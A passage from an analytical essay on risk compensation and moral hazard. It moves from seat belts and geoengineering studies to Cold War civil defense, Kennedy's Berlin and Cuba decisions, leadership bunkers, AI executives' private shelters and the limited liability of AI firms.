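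Laboratory evidence suggests that seat belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. The break-even ratio is therefore between 1.67 and 2, so belted drivers would need to have 67 to 100 percent more accidents of the same severity to cancel the benefit, which is far more than the increase in any of the belt studies.

The test may still have missed some compensation. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the government claimed 5,536. A rough calculation from the laboratory figures gives about 5,000, assuming that belted and unbelted people crash equally often. Cohen and Einav's estimate may be lower partly because drivers responded to belts by speeding on highways, where they endanger few pedestrians. Or the last people to buckle up may differ from the rest in ways that make belts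 save fewer of them.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the study and extended it to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among occupants by 5 to 9 percent. In most of their calculations, deaths outside the cars did not change. But when they gave larger states more weight, three of four calculations showed more such deaths after a state tightened an existing law, as Peltzman's theory predicts.

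Racing drivers seem to behave differently. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged, because the drivers, who bore the loss themselves, became more reckless as their cars became safer.

Outside cars, the findings also vary with the type of protection and who uses it. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, cites a meta-analysis that found bicycle helmets reduced injuries, with limited evidence of any harmful effect. It also cites an experiment in which men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet on.

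Drugs that prevent HIV infection are a useful case because people's trust in them has changed over time. Several randomized trials found no increase in participants' reported sexual risk-taking, according to *A Decade of HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*, though a later study linked the drugs to less condom use. *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed, with increased risk-taking showing up more in recent studies. That would make sense if people take more risks once they learn that a protection works.

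### Whether a backup plan weakens support for prevention

Many people worry that the public will care less about cutting emissions once it hears of solar geoengineering, a backup that would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space without removing the greenhouse gases that cause warming. Climate researchers have run experiments on this question, which is closer to the one about shelters.

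*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned a few pence by answering questions and could give money to climate charities. The study also recorded whether they clicked on climate petitions, supported a carbon tax or intended to reduce their own emissions.

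Reading about geoengineering had no significant effect on any of this. A small study can miss a real effect, so Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested whether their data ruled out an effect large enough to matter, and concluded that it did. Among earlier experiments, one found that information about geoengineering reduced support for cutting emissions, two found that it increased support or willingness to pay, and another found no change.

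In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect*, Merk and Wagner ran a much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people. They showed people different messages and measured support for a large environmental organization. Mentioning geoengineering made little or no difference, except when the messenger or the wording was extreme. This exception matters for civil defense because officials did not always describe it in a balanced way. A message like Libby's 90 to 95 percent is closer to the extreme kind.

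People shift their priorities when they have to choose between prevention and protection. Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel (2024), in *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation*, gave 2,182 Germans 10 euros each to divide between cutting emissions and protecting Germany from the effects of climate change. Those who became more worried about nearby dangers gave more to protection, and those who became more worried about distant, global ones gave more to cutting emissions. But participants could give more to one only by giving less to the other, so the experiment could not show whether protection makes people careless. It is better evidence for Pauling's worry that shelters would take resources from preventing war.

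In the United States, the answer depends partly on political party. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2026) found in *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* that Democrats supported cutting emissions more strongly than adapting to climate change, regardless of how the researchers presented adaptation. They thought that presenting adaptation as a response to extreme weather could win over Republicans but might draw attention away from long-term dangers.

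Experiments like these cannot show what governments would have done without the backup. SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, a guide to solar geoengineering, points out that nobody can know whether attention to adaptation has already slowed emission cuts, because we can't compare our world with one where adaptation got no attention.

### What Americans thought of shelters and evacuation

Researchers also asked Americans directly about civil defense, but rarely about the risks they wanted their leaders to take. *The fallout-shelter owners* (Berrien, Schulman and Amarel, 1963) examined how people who had shelters formed their attitudes. Studying owners raises the same difficulty as studying belt wearers. Someone who builds a shelter was probably already more worried about war than his neighbors, so the shelter may not explain a later difference between them.

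Brodie reported that only 2.2 percent of a national sample of 1,434 people, or about 32 people, said they had set up a fallout shelter. That is still several times the rate implied by the estimate of one shelter for every 266 households. Some respondents may have counted a basement stocked with canned food as a shelter.

In June 1963 Solomon, a psychologist, summarized the research for a House subcommittee. He said that merely taking part in a shelter program might lead the public to believe that war was closer. This effect would differ from risk compensation, which starts from a feeling of safety. It might make people more cautious or, as the Boston professors feared, resigned to war.

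Solomon also described public opinion as solidly against shelters, which is hard to reconcile with national surveys from the same period. Nehnevajsa, a sociologist at the University of Pittsburgh, reported that 81 percent of Americans in 1963 thought it desirable to evacuate cities and areas near military bases in a tense situation before a war. The share was 84 percent in 1964, 71 percent in 1966 and 58 percent in 1972. More than three-quarters still favored public shelters in 1972.

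The difference may come from what people thought they were being asked to do. They could approve of a government shelter without doing anything themselves, whereas in 1961 the government had asked families to build their own. Nehnevajsa noted that high approval had never turned into public demand for civil defense. A change in the question's wording may also explain part of the fall in support for evacuation. Until 1966 the question included a promise that fallout shelters would be available in the safer areas, which was missing in 1972.

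Two of his findings bear on the fear that protection would win public consent for a dangerous policy. Approval of evacuation was unrelated to how likely people thought war was, so its supporters do not seem to have been unusually complacent. People who favored evacuation also tended to favor anti-missile defenses for American cities, yet the public was just as ready to accept an agreement with the Soviet Union to limit those defenses.

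Neither finding shows how a working shelter would have affected anyone's opinions. Nehnevajsa asked whether evacuation was desirable, but he did not ask the disputed question, which was whether people would want the president to take a harder line over Berlin if they had somewhere safe to go.

### From drivers to presidents

Complete compensation is uncommon in this research. Peltzman's study and the Formula One study found it, but Crandall and Graham found only partial compensation, as did Chirinko and Harper, and the best studies of seat-belt laws found little or none. This tally is rough, and the studies differ widely in quality, but it is evidence against the idea that people generally take enough extra risk to cancel any gain in safety. If presidents behaved like ordinary drivers, a plan that really halved the deaths in a war would save lives on balance.

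There are good reasons to doubt that leaders respond to added safety as ordinary drivers do. An ordinary driver who takes more risk gets home a few minutes earlier, while a president might save an alliance or force a rival to back down. The rival is trying to do the same to him. This makes him more like a Formula One driver, who loses the race if he slows down while the others use their safer cars to go faster. A president also risks other people's lives, which gives him less reason than a racing driver to hold back.

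Drivers also learn from their mistakes, since they drive every day and have near misses. Nobody can test a shelter program in a real nuclear war before deciding how far to trust it. A president could therefore ignore the shelters, as people may have discounted the HIV drugs at first. Or he could accept an untested official estimate and run into the false-belief problem.

Another weakness of the climate experiments is that their participants decide so little. In an online discussion of a new survey experiment, *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Corry (2025) found it unsurprising that a short text barely moved opinions. He objected to the conclusion that worry about moral hazard should therefore not discourage research, because public opinion may not determine whether governments cut emissions. A leader's advisers, budget and rivals may matter more.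 Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention a game in which "citizens" showed no moral hazard, but players in the role of policymakers somewhat expected them to. Leaders may therefore act on a fear about the public that its behavior does not support.

Averages are a poor guide to the danger because one reckless president could start a war, while a road-safety researcher can ignore one reckless driver among thousands of careful ones. The weaker a civil defense program is, the smaller the increase in risk that would cancel the lives it saves, and the harder it is to rule out that increase. For a program as weak as the real one, a 5 percent increase would be enough. A study of seat belts can show that drivers did not double their accidents, but it cannot show that a president would stay below that threshold.

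## What leaders did in nuclear crises

President Kennedy asked about civil defense during both the Berlin and the Cuban crises, while he was deciding how far to push the Soviet Union. American intelligence agencies tried to work out whether Soviet leaders trusted their own civil defense program enough to take bigger risks.

The strongest support for the critics would be a case in which a leader asks how well his people are protected, gets an encouraging answer, and then accepts a risk he had been avoiding. A case in which a leader drops a risky plan because he learns that his people are exposed would be nearly as strong, since better protection might have let him go ahead. Asking about protection proves little by itself, because any responsible leader would ask, whatever he meant to do. If a leader runs a great risk knowing that his people are unprotected, that is evidence that other things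 matter more to him than protection.

### Berlin, 1961

On July 20, 1961, five days before his Berlin broadcast, Kennedy heard a secret briefing on the effects of a nuclear war. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small staff, prepared such a report every year. The National Security Archive (2014), which published excerpts, says the 1961 report described a Soviet surprise attack in the fall of 1963. The attack would have killed 48 to 71 million Americans outright, and fallout at its worst would have covered 45 to 71 percent of the nation's homes. After a month, 67 million people would have been dead in the Soviet Union and 76 million in China.

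Kennedy asked how long people would have to stay in shelters after an attack. A member of the subcommittee answered that it would be about two weeks, with some qualifications. Colonel Howard Burris recorded the exchange in a memo for Vice President Johnson, which The American Prospect (1994) published.

The order of events gives the critics only limited support. Kennedy asked about shelters and was told that people could come out after two weeks. Within days, he promised to meet force with force and requested money for fallout protection. But the two weeks referred only to the time people would have to spend in shelters, and Kennedy was told in the same briefing that tens of millions of Americans would die immediately. He had also asked Congress for civil defense in May, two months before the briefing.

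Kennedy's advisers were already arguing about how much risk to take. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, thought that only American readiness for nuclear war would deter Khrushchev, and that negotiating early would do harm. Arthur Schlesinger objected that nobody had defined the nuclear option, and that Kennedy was entitled to know "concretely what nuclear war is likely to mean" before choosing it. Kennedy leaned toward negotiation.

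The briefing seems to have appalled Kennedy. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric remembered him walking out partway through. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recalled him saying afterward, "And we call ourselves the human race," though accounts differ on whether he said it that day. Rusk wrote in his memoirs that the briefing convinced anyone with doubts that "a nuclear war must never be fought." Both men admired Kennedy and were recalling these events in old age, but they describe a president who became more cautious after hearing the briefing's figures.

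The American Prospect instead read the Burris memo as the record of a plan for an American surprise attack in late 1963. On this reading, the shelters were meant to protect Americans from fallout that drifted back from the Soviet Union. If that were right, it would be strong evidence for the critics, because the government would have been building shelters to make its own first strike bearable.

The excerpts from the report undercut this reading because they describe a Soviet surprise attack. Such an attack might have left half the country's homes under fallout, which was an ordinary reason to want shelters. But the magazine had some basis for its reading, since Kennedy asked at the meeting what damage a preemptive American attack would do and what would happen if the United States struck in the winter of 1962. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, promised to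 answer the question about damage in private.

White House officials looked more closely at a first strike that autumn. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, a memo dated September 5, 1961, Kennedy's aide Carl Kaysen argued that the existing war plan might be wrong for the Berlin crisis because it was essentially designed to answer a Soviet attack. The plan was also enormous, and the National Security Archive notes that under it the United States would have bombed China even if China had stayed out of the war.

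Kaysen wanted the military to consider a smaller strike on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It was meant to limit damage to the United States and its allies, while holding some weapons back to deter the Soviet Union from using whatever it had left. A president who believed in this counterforce plan would have had much the same reason to be bold as one who believed in shelters.

Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reports that Kennedy and key officials briefly considered such a strike in case the crisis turned violent. In September Kennedy asked about its feasibility and the danger of a false alarm. On September 20 he met General Thomas Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles. Only a brief record of their conversation survives, and little of it deals with Kennedy's questions.

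So we don't know what answer Kennedy got, and the crisis never became violent enough that he had to choose. He called up 150,000 reservists, sent a token column of troops to West Berlin and left the Berlin Wall standing. He took some risk of war by standing firm, but nothing in these records connects that decision to shelters or to the first-strike study.

The hope of limiting the damage soon faded. In its last annual report in 1963, the subcommittee found that both countries would suffer very severely even if the United States struck first. Kennedy concluded that they had reached a "nuclear stalemate."

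### Cuba, October 1962

In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy came closer to doing what the critics feared. On October 22 he announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The next evening, at a meeting of the advisers known as the ExComm, he heard from Steuart Pittman, the assistant secretary of defense in charge of civil defense.

Pittman said that about 92 million people lived within reach of missiles with a range of 1,100 miles, and that buildings in that area had fallout shelter space for 40 million of them. Most of the spaces he counted would cut radiation to a hundredth or less of the outdoor level, but stocking them was behind schedule.

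On the tape of the meeting, Kennedy says that trouble in the next ten days would most likely come from an American decision to invade Cuba, because the Soviet side might then fire some of the missiles. He asks whether the government could evacuate the threatened cities before the invasion if it had five to seven days' notice. He sets aside all-out war and imagines an attack with 10 or 15 missiles. The CIA's *Executive Committee Meeting on 23 October 1962* (1962), a memo by the agency's director, John McCone, records Kennedy's worry as being about four or five.

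Pittman said that the protection against fallout was in the cities and that the countryside had very little. So people who fled the blast would be in the open when the fallout came down. Officials thought they could quietly move food, obtain more space and put up shelter signs. McCone concluded that not much could or would be done, and that anything they did would cause "a great deal of publicity and public alarm."

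Kennedy still asked Pittman for special recommendations for the southeastern states "during the period of a possible invasion of Cuba," and expected to review them the next day, according to the JFK Library's *Record of Action of the Second Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 26* (1962) shows that by that date the ExComm had agreed to begin preliminary measures but not a crash program.

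These records are the critics' best evidence from inside a crisis. Kennedy asked what the government could do to protect the cities so that he could invade Cuba, rather than in case of a surprise Soviet attack. He learned that it could do very little, and he did not invade.

The timing suggests that the lack of protection did not hold Kennedy back. He had chosen the blockade before Pittman briefed him, and after hearing Pittman's answer he kept the invasion under consideration and asked for a civil defense plan to go with it. Three days later the ExComm declined to start a crash program, but at the same meeting it discussed how to increase the pressure on Cuba and the Soviet Union. If Kennedy had ruled out an invasion because cities were exposed, one would expect some sign of it at that meeting. Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to withdraw the missiles, so Kennedy did not have to decide whether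 to invade.

Kennedy had other reasons not to invade. An invasion would have killed Soviet soldiers, and he feared that Khrushchev would respond by moving against West Berlin. Better shelters would not have helped with either problem. Nobody can know whether he would have ordered the invasion if Pittman had told him that all 92 million people had somewhere safe to go.

There is a small piece of evidence about how the other side saw American shelters. A collection that includes the CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) also contains what appears to be a translated Soviet text, which claims that the crisis showed "the complete inability" of American civil defense to do its job. If Khrushchev thought so at the time, he backed down before a president whose people he believed to be exposed. That is awkward for those who argued that shelters were needed for bargaining strength. (The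 United States had far more nuclear weapons, and it also made concessions, including a promise not to invade Cuba.)

### Whether civil defense made Soviet leaders bolder

In the 1970s, many Americans who wanted more civil defense began to argue that the Soviet program could make Soviet leaders readier to risk war, as critics had argued about the American program. Leon Gouré, who had studied Soviet civil defense for years, described elaborate plans to empty the cities within 72 hours of an order. T. K. Jones thought that evacuation and protected factories would let the Soviet Union recover quickly. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, warned in Foreign Affairs in 1976 that Soviet civil defense could help give the Soviet Union an advantage over the United States in a crisis.

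One worry, held by the Heritage Foundation, was that Soviet leaders might strike first because they expected to survive retaliation. The other was that they might turn to nuclear blackmail.

American intelligence analysts took the Soviet civil defense program seriously. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) described it as a continuing nationwide effort under military control. The National Security Archive has published casualty estimates from that year, which depend almost entirely on how much time the Soviet Union would have to prepare.

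| Time to prepare | Soviet deaths | Deaths and injuries together |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 24 hours | over 50 million | over 100 million |
| Two to three days | 15 to 20 million | 50 million |
| More than seven days | 5 to 10 million | 20 million |

On these figures, a week's preparation would cut deaths to a fifth or less. War would have to become at least five times as likely to cancel that gain, so if this kind of protection emboldens anyone, it should have emboldened Soviet leaders.

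The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders' current civil defenses would not "embolden them deliberately" to expose the country to a higher risk of nuclear attack. The analysts thought these leaders had a favorable view of their program and almost certainly believed that it improved the country's chance of surviving. But a nuclear war was so uncertain that the leaders could not be confident of how much protection they would get. In a separate estimate that spring, the CIA (1978) judged a deliberate attack on NATO highly unlikely, because Soviet leaders saw possible escalation to nuclear war as a threat to their country's existence.

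Weinstein's Army War College study, *The Strategic Implications of Civil Defense* (1983), found many reasons for Soviet leaders to doubt their civil defense program. The Soviet Union had never practiced fully evacuating a major city. No divided highway connected any two Soviet cities, most railroads had a single track, and few families owned a car. About 17 million people were supposed to walk 30 miles, at one and a half miles an hour, and then build their own shelters, possibly in frozen ground. Blast shelters could hold about 110,000 officials and a quarter to a half of essential workers, but the CIA estimated that each person would have only half a square meter to one square meter of space. Even Jones conceded that city shelters could not help much against an attack designed to kill the population.

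During the week of preparation, American forces would see the cities emptying and go on alert, so more of their weapons would survive a Soviet attack. Soviet leaders also had to consider the dangers that the Office of Technology Assessment saw in any evacuation during a crisis, American or Soviet. To reduce deaths to 5 or 10 million, a government had to give up surprise and risk provoking the attack it feared.

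Weinstein also doubted that Soviet leaders cared most about the number of survivors. The missile bases and main industrial centers lay in areas where ethnic Russians were concentrated, so even an attack on military targets would kill Russians disproportionately. The Communist Party could lose control of the other nationalities and of Eastern Europe even if most Soviet citizens survived the war, so shelters would do little to reassure leaders whose worst fear was the collapse of their state.

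All of this is reasonable, but Americans inferred it without records of what Soviet leaders told one another. The 1978 judgment also covers only the civil defenses of the time and a deliberate choice to accept more risk, whereas a leader can also drift into danger by standing firm a little longer at each step of a crisis. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* found that the Soviet Union saw its program as an advantage over the United States. It concluded that Soviet leaders in a crisis would still base their decisions on "many military, political, and other factors," which could have included civil defense.

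Soviet leaders' behavior fits the skeptical view better. According to the CIA's 1969 report, civil defense activity in the Soviet Union rose generally after 1966. Khrushchev's two big gambles, over Berlin and Cuba, came before that, when the country was less well protected and had far fewer missiles. His successors had a larger civil defense program and many more missiles but never challenged the United States so directly again. Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him in 1964, partly for recklessness, so the change of leaders may explain this better than shelters do. Still, it is hard to find evidence in this history that the Soviet government became bolder as its shelters improved.

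### Countries with shelters for most of their people

A few countries built the shelters that American planners only proposed. Switzerland has about nine million shelter places, roughly one for each resident, after decades of laws requiring shelters in new buildings. Finland has room for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, and Sweden for about 7 million of its more than 10 million.

None of these countries became known for nuclear brinkmanship, but they had little opportunity for it. They had no nuclear weapons, and they were preparing to defend their own territory or to live through a war between other countries. No Swiss president had to decide whether to risk Zurich to defend West Berlin. These countries may also have built shelters because they were already cautious.

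Sweden is slightly more informative. It built shelters on a large scale during the 1950s and 1960s while studying whether to build its own atomic bomb, and then gave up the idea of building one. In at least this case, a government with well-protected cities did not seek more dangerous ways to use its strength. Finland joined NATO in 2023 despite Russian warnings, but it had kept its shelters through decades of careful neutrality. Russia's invasion of Ukraine explains the change much better than the shelters do.

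### What happens when researchers count crises

Political scientists have also asked whether a nuclear advantage helps a country get its way. In a 2013 article in International Organization, Matthew Kroenig starts from the same reasoning as the critics and adds that the country with more to lose should back down first.

Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001, divided into 52 observations that each recorded how one country did against one opponent. He counted a country as superior if it had more nuclear warheads than its opponent, and as successful if it achieved its basic goals. Superior countries succeeded more than half the time, and their opponents less than a fifth of the time. The advantage remained when he allowed for other differences, such as conventional military strength and how much each side had at stake.

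Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a more skeptical conclusion in the same issue of the journal. They examined about 200 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force unless another changed its behavior or gave something up. Nuclear-armed states got their way in about a fifth of their cases, compared with about a third for states without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no sign that nuclear weapons made such threats more effective, even after allowing for the possibility that nuclear states take on harder disputes.

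These findings conflict less than they seem to. Kroenig counted a country as successful if it held on to what it already had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at demands for change. Nuclear weapons might help a country resist demands without helping it get its own demands met. Sechser and Fuhrmann also compared countries with and without nuclear weapons, and many of the targets in their sample could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so we can learn little from their results about a leader whose own cities are at risk.

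Kroenig's study is the more relevant to the question about shelters, but a lead in warheads is only a rough measure of protection. Extra warheads mostly increase the damage a country can do to its enemy. They reduce the damage to its own people only if it uses them to destroy the enemy's weapons first. The country with more warheads might therefore win a crisis because its opponent is more frightened, without becoming any readier to take risks itself.

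The American Prospect cites an estimate that the United States had about 2,000 bombers and more than 200 long-range missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, while the Soviet Union had about 135 long-range bombers and a few unreliable missiles. Kroenig would count this as overwhelming superiority, and the United States did get its way. But Kennedy was worried about a handful of missiles in Cuba, and having far more bombers did not protect the people those missiles could reach.

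David Logan argued in International Security in 2022 that simple warhead counts are a poor measure of the nuclear balance, and that governments have judged it in several ways. Both sides of the original dispute have defended their positions in books. More data would help, but nuclear crises are rare, and Kroenig's 52 observations come from only 20 crises.

None of those 20 crises ended in nuclear war, but that is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each crisis had carried an independent 14 percent chance of nuclear war, all 20 would still have ended without one about 5 percent of the time. The true chance could be almost anything below 14 percent. With the underlying risk this uncertain, nobody could tell whether shelters had raised it by a few percent.

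A direct test would require a crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which at least one had good reason to think most of its people would survive a war. The United States never had that protection. The Soviet Union might have come close with a week to prepare, but it never ordered its cities to evacuate during a crisis with the United States. Israel, which most experts believe has nuclear weapons, has built shelters on a large scale, but the rockets and missiles that have hit it carried conventional explosives.

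## When leaders are protected and the public is not

The United States never protected most of its people from nuclear attack, but in the 1950s it began building deep bunkers for the officials who would decide whether to fight a nuclear war. These bunkers fit the strict definition of moral hazard much better than public shelters do, because a president inside one could hope to survive a war in which nearly all the deaths would be among people outside.

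The case for the bunkers has to rest on what a surviving government could do, because the number of lives they might save cannot justify them. Suppose a war would kill 100 million Americans and the bunkers would save 10,000 officials. The break-even ratio is then 1.0001, so the saving disappears if the bunkers make war 0.01 percent more likely.

### Raven Rock, Mount Weather and the Greenbrier

Raven Rock, inside a mountain in Pennsylvania, would have served as a second Pentagon. Mount Weather, about 50 miles west of Washington in Virginia, had room for the president, the cabinet and the Supreme Court. Congress had a bunker with about 1,100 beds under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The government kept the bunker secret for three decades, until the reporter Ted Gup described it in The Washington Post in 1992.

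These bunkers were the core of the plans for "continuity of government," which meant keeping a lawful chain of command alive after an attack. According to Vice's review of Garrett Graff's history of the plans, they covered Washington's leaders, a few heads of private companies, and symbols such as the Liberty Bell. The plans hardly ever worked in tests, so a president who knew the results had little reason to count on surviving.

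The main strategic argument for the bunkers is that they discourage an attack meant to kill the leadership first. If one missile on Washington could kill everyone with authority to order retaliation, Soviet leaders might hope to escape retaliation. They would gain nothing by killing the president if a successor in a mountain bunker could still give the order. The president could also take time to check a warning of attack, because the country could still retaliate if he died. If he did, a surviving successor could negotiate an end to the war.

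A government can also solve this problem by letting more people order a launch. Eisenhower gave certain military commanders the power to launch a strike if he was unavailable, according to Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014). Delegating this power also makes killing the president pointless, but it raises the danger of an unauthorized or mistaken launch, so bunkers seem the better solution.

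The argument is sound, but it requires only that someone with authority survives, not that the president does. A government could put a successor in Mount Weather and leave the president, who makes the decisions in the crisis, exposed in Washington. That would keep most of the deterrent benefit and remove most of the moral hazard. Something like this is likely anyway, because a missile could arrive before the president reached Mount Weather, and if he moved there early, Soviet leaders might take it as a sign that he was about to attack.

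### Scarry's objection

Elaine Scarry, a Harvard professor who works on literature and political theory, attacked this arrangement in her book *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). Her main objection is about who has the right to decide. In *The floor of the world* (Scarry, 2014), an extract from the book, she argues that nuclear weapons have in effect made the president an elected monarch.

Scarry argues that under the American Constitution, Congress had to declare war and a large part of the population had to agree to fight it. She told Harvard Magazine that soldiers "ratify a war," citing the American Civil War, in which 250,000 Confederate soldiers deserted and helped to end the war. A president who can kill millions with a few people's help needs neither Congress nor an army of volunteers or conscripts, so citizens still bear the risk of war but no longer have a say in it.

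Bunkers built for leaders leave the public unprotected. Keefe's review of *Thermonuclear Monarchy* contrasts them with the Swiss shelters, which are based partly on the principle that a democracy must guarantee "an equality of survival."

Defenders of the president's authority can reply that Congress could not debate a declaration of war while missiles were in the air. This is a good argument about retaliation, but it applies poorly to a first strike. Kaysen's plan for Berlin and the threats Kahn wanted to make over Western Europe would both have left time for a vote, at least in principle.

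Equal protection would not resolve the critics' worry either. If the United States had protected its public as Switzerland did, a president would no longer have been much safer than other Americans, but risk compensation could still have made him bolder. Scarry proposes abolishing the weapons and, until then, giving the decision back to Congress and the public, so that the people who would bear the loss can refuse the risk.

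### Did a leader's own safety ever change a decision?

In the best-known accounts of the Berlin and Cuban crises, no leader accepts a risk because he himself would be safe. When Kennedy asked about shelters in July 1961 and October 1962, he meant shelters for the public.

Several officials also disliked the idea of surviving without their families. Tip O'Neill, a former Speaker of the House, told Gup that he lost interest in the Greenbrier bunker when he learned that his wife could not come. During the Cuban crisis, an aide heard Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, say that he would not go to a shelter and would be at home in Virginia. People told these stories years later, and the officials never had to make the choice, so the stories may overstate their resolve. Still, they suggest that a place in a bunker was little comfort to officials whose families, cities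 and country would remain outside.

The effect could be small for a president who cares about the public. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 2 million lives and the war would kill 100 million. Suppose the president counts his own death as heavily as the deaths of 10 million strangers. Without a bunker, he stands firm at any risk of war up to 1.8 percent. With a perfect bunker, his limit is 2 percent, only a tenth higher, even though he values his own life so highly. The effect could be much larger for a leader who cares about nobody else, because the bunker removes almost all of the loss as he sees it.

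American planners thought Soviet leaders might value their own survival and control above their citizens' lives. Partly for that reason, Carter's Presidential Directive 59 put more emphasis in 1980 on attacking the Soviet government's command posts. If the planners were right, the bunkers that the Soviet Union built for its officials mattered more than its evacuation plans. But this was a guess about how Soviet leaders thought, much like the guesses about their civil defense.

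No American record shows a president emboldened by his bunker, but that is weak evidence that none was, because a president would be unlikely to tell his advisers so. Historians also learn of nuclear decisions very late. Harvard Magazine lists nine occasions on which presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons or came close to it, including one after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969. Scarry says that the public knew nothing about eight of the nine at the time and found out 30 or 40 years later.

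### Fisher's proposal

In 1981 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialized in negotiation, published a proposal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to make the president confront the effects of war rather than shelter him from them, as a bunker does. Fisher was troubled by the president's distance from the killing he might order. President Nixon had illustrated that distance in 1974, when he told the press that he could pick up a telephone and "in 25 minutes 70 million people will be dead."

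An officer follows the president everywhere with a briefcase the president would need to order a nuclear attack. Fisher suggested putting the necessary code in a small capsule and implanting it in a volunteer, who would carry a heavy butcher knife instead of a briefcase. To get the code, the president would have to kill the volunteer with his own hands. Fisher wanted him to look at one person and understand what an innocent death is before ordering the deaths of tens of millions more.

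Fisher's idea makes sense only if millions of deaths on a chart are too abstract for a president to feel fully, because one more death would make no difference to a president who did. A bunker protects the president from some of the harm of a war, while the capsule makes him face a small part of that harm before the war begins. The capsule works rather like an insurance deductible, which makes a careless tourist pay for the first thousand dollars of damage to a rental car.

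Fisher reported that friends in the Pentagon were horrified. They said having to kill someone would distort the president's judgment, and that he might never push the button. Their reaction contains a serious objection, though Fisher's supporters tend to hear it as proof of his point. If Soviet leaders thought the president could not bring himself to use the knife, they might be readier to attack.

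How much the capsule would weaken deterrence depends on the threat. A president whose country had just lost tens of millions of people might not hesitate long over killing one volunteer, and Soviet leaders could hardly count on him to hesitate. A threat to use nuclear weapons first, over Berlin for example, would be much harder to believe if the president had to kill someone in his office before carrying it out. The capsule would therefore most weaken Kahn's Type II deterrence, which the critics of shelters already thought too tempting. Anyone who believed that the threat of first use kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe had good reason to reject Fisher's idea.

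The proposal would also restrain squeamish presidents, who were probably cautious to begin with, but not ruthless ones, who would use the knife. No president adopted it.

### Shelters for people who build AI

Some leaders of AI companies have also made private preparations for disaster. The most quoted example comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In 2023 he told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

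According to *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025), the former chief scientist said the scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology. So the danger he described came from people who wanted the AI, rather than from the AI itself. He added that going into the bunker would be optional. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping* points out that it is unclear whom he meant by "we" when he talked about building the bunker, and neither account says that anyone started to build it.

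Other cases involve real property but have a weaker connection to AI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has a 1,400-acre estate in Hawaii, where work reportedly began as early as 2014. The plans include an underground space of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Asked whether it was a doomsday bunker, he said no and called it "just like a little shelter, it's like a basement." Harrison Dupré's *Just in Case* recalls that Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 about his emergency supplies and his land in Big Sur, California. The dangers he named included an attack by AI, a lethal synthetic virus and nuclear war. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, has called such preparations "apocalypse insurance" and claimed that about half of the super-wealthy have some.

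Early employees of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked into buying isolated land in the United States as an escape plan in case AI got out of control, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Ynet's *אפילו המפתחים מפחדים* ("Even the developers are afraid").

None of this shows that anyone took a greater risk at work because he had somewhere to hide. Comparing AI executives who have shelters with those who don't would have the same problem as studying shelter owners in the 1960s, since the most worried people may be both the best prepared and the most careful. The protection is doubtful too. A former bodyguard told a BBC journalist that in a real disaster his team's first priority would be to get rid of their billionaire employer and take the bunker for themselves.

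### Damages beyond what a firm can pay

Ordinary company law protects AI companies more dependably. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. The company itself can pay damages only until its money runs out.

Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that every AI company would be "judgment-proof", the legal term for being unable to pay what it owes, after a large enough catastrophe. An AI system could help someone cause a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, or of the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate.

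Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the market valued it at about $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and later at closer to $1 trillion. That lower figure equals the cost of eight Katrinas but only a sixteenth of the cost of the pandemic, and the company would be worth much less after such a disaster because few investors would expect future profits. Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." The buyers accepted that warning and can lose only their stake, but nobody asked for the consent of the people who might bear the losses Anthropic couldn't cover.

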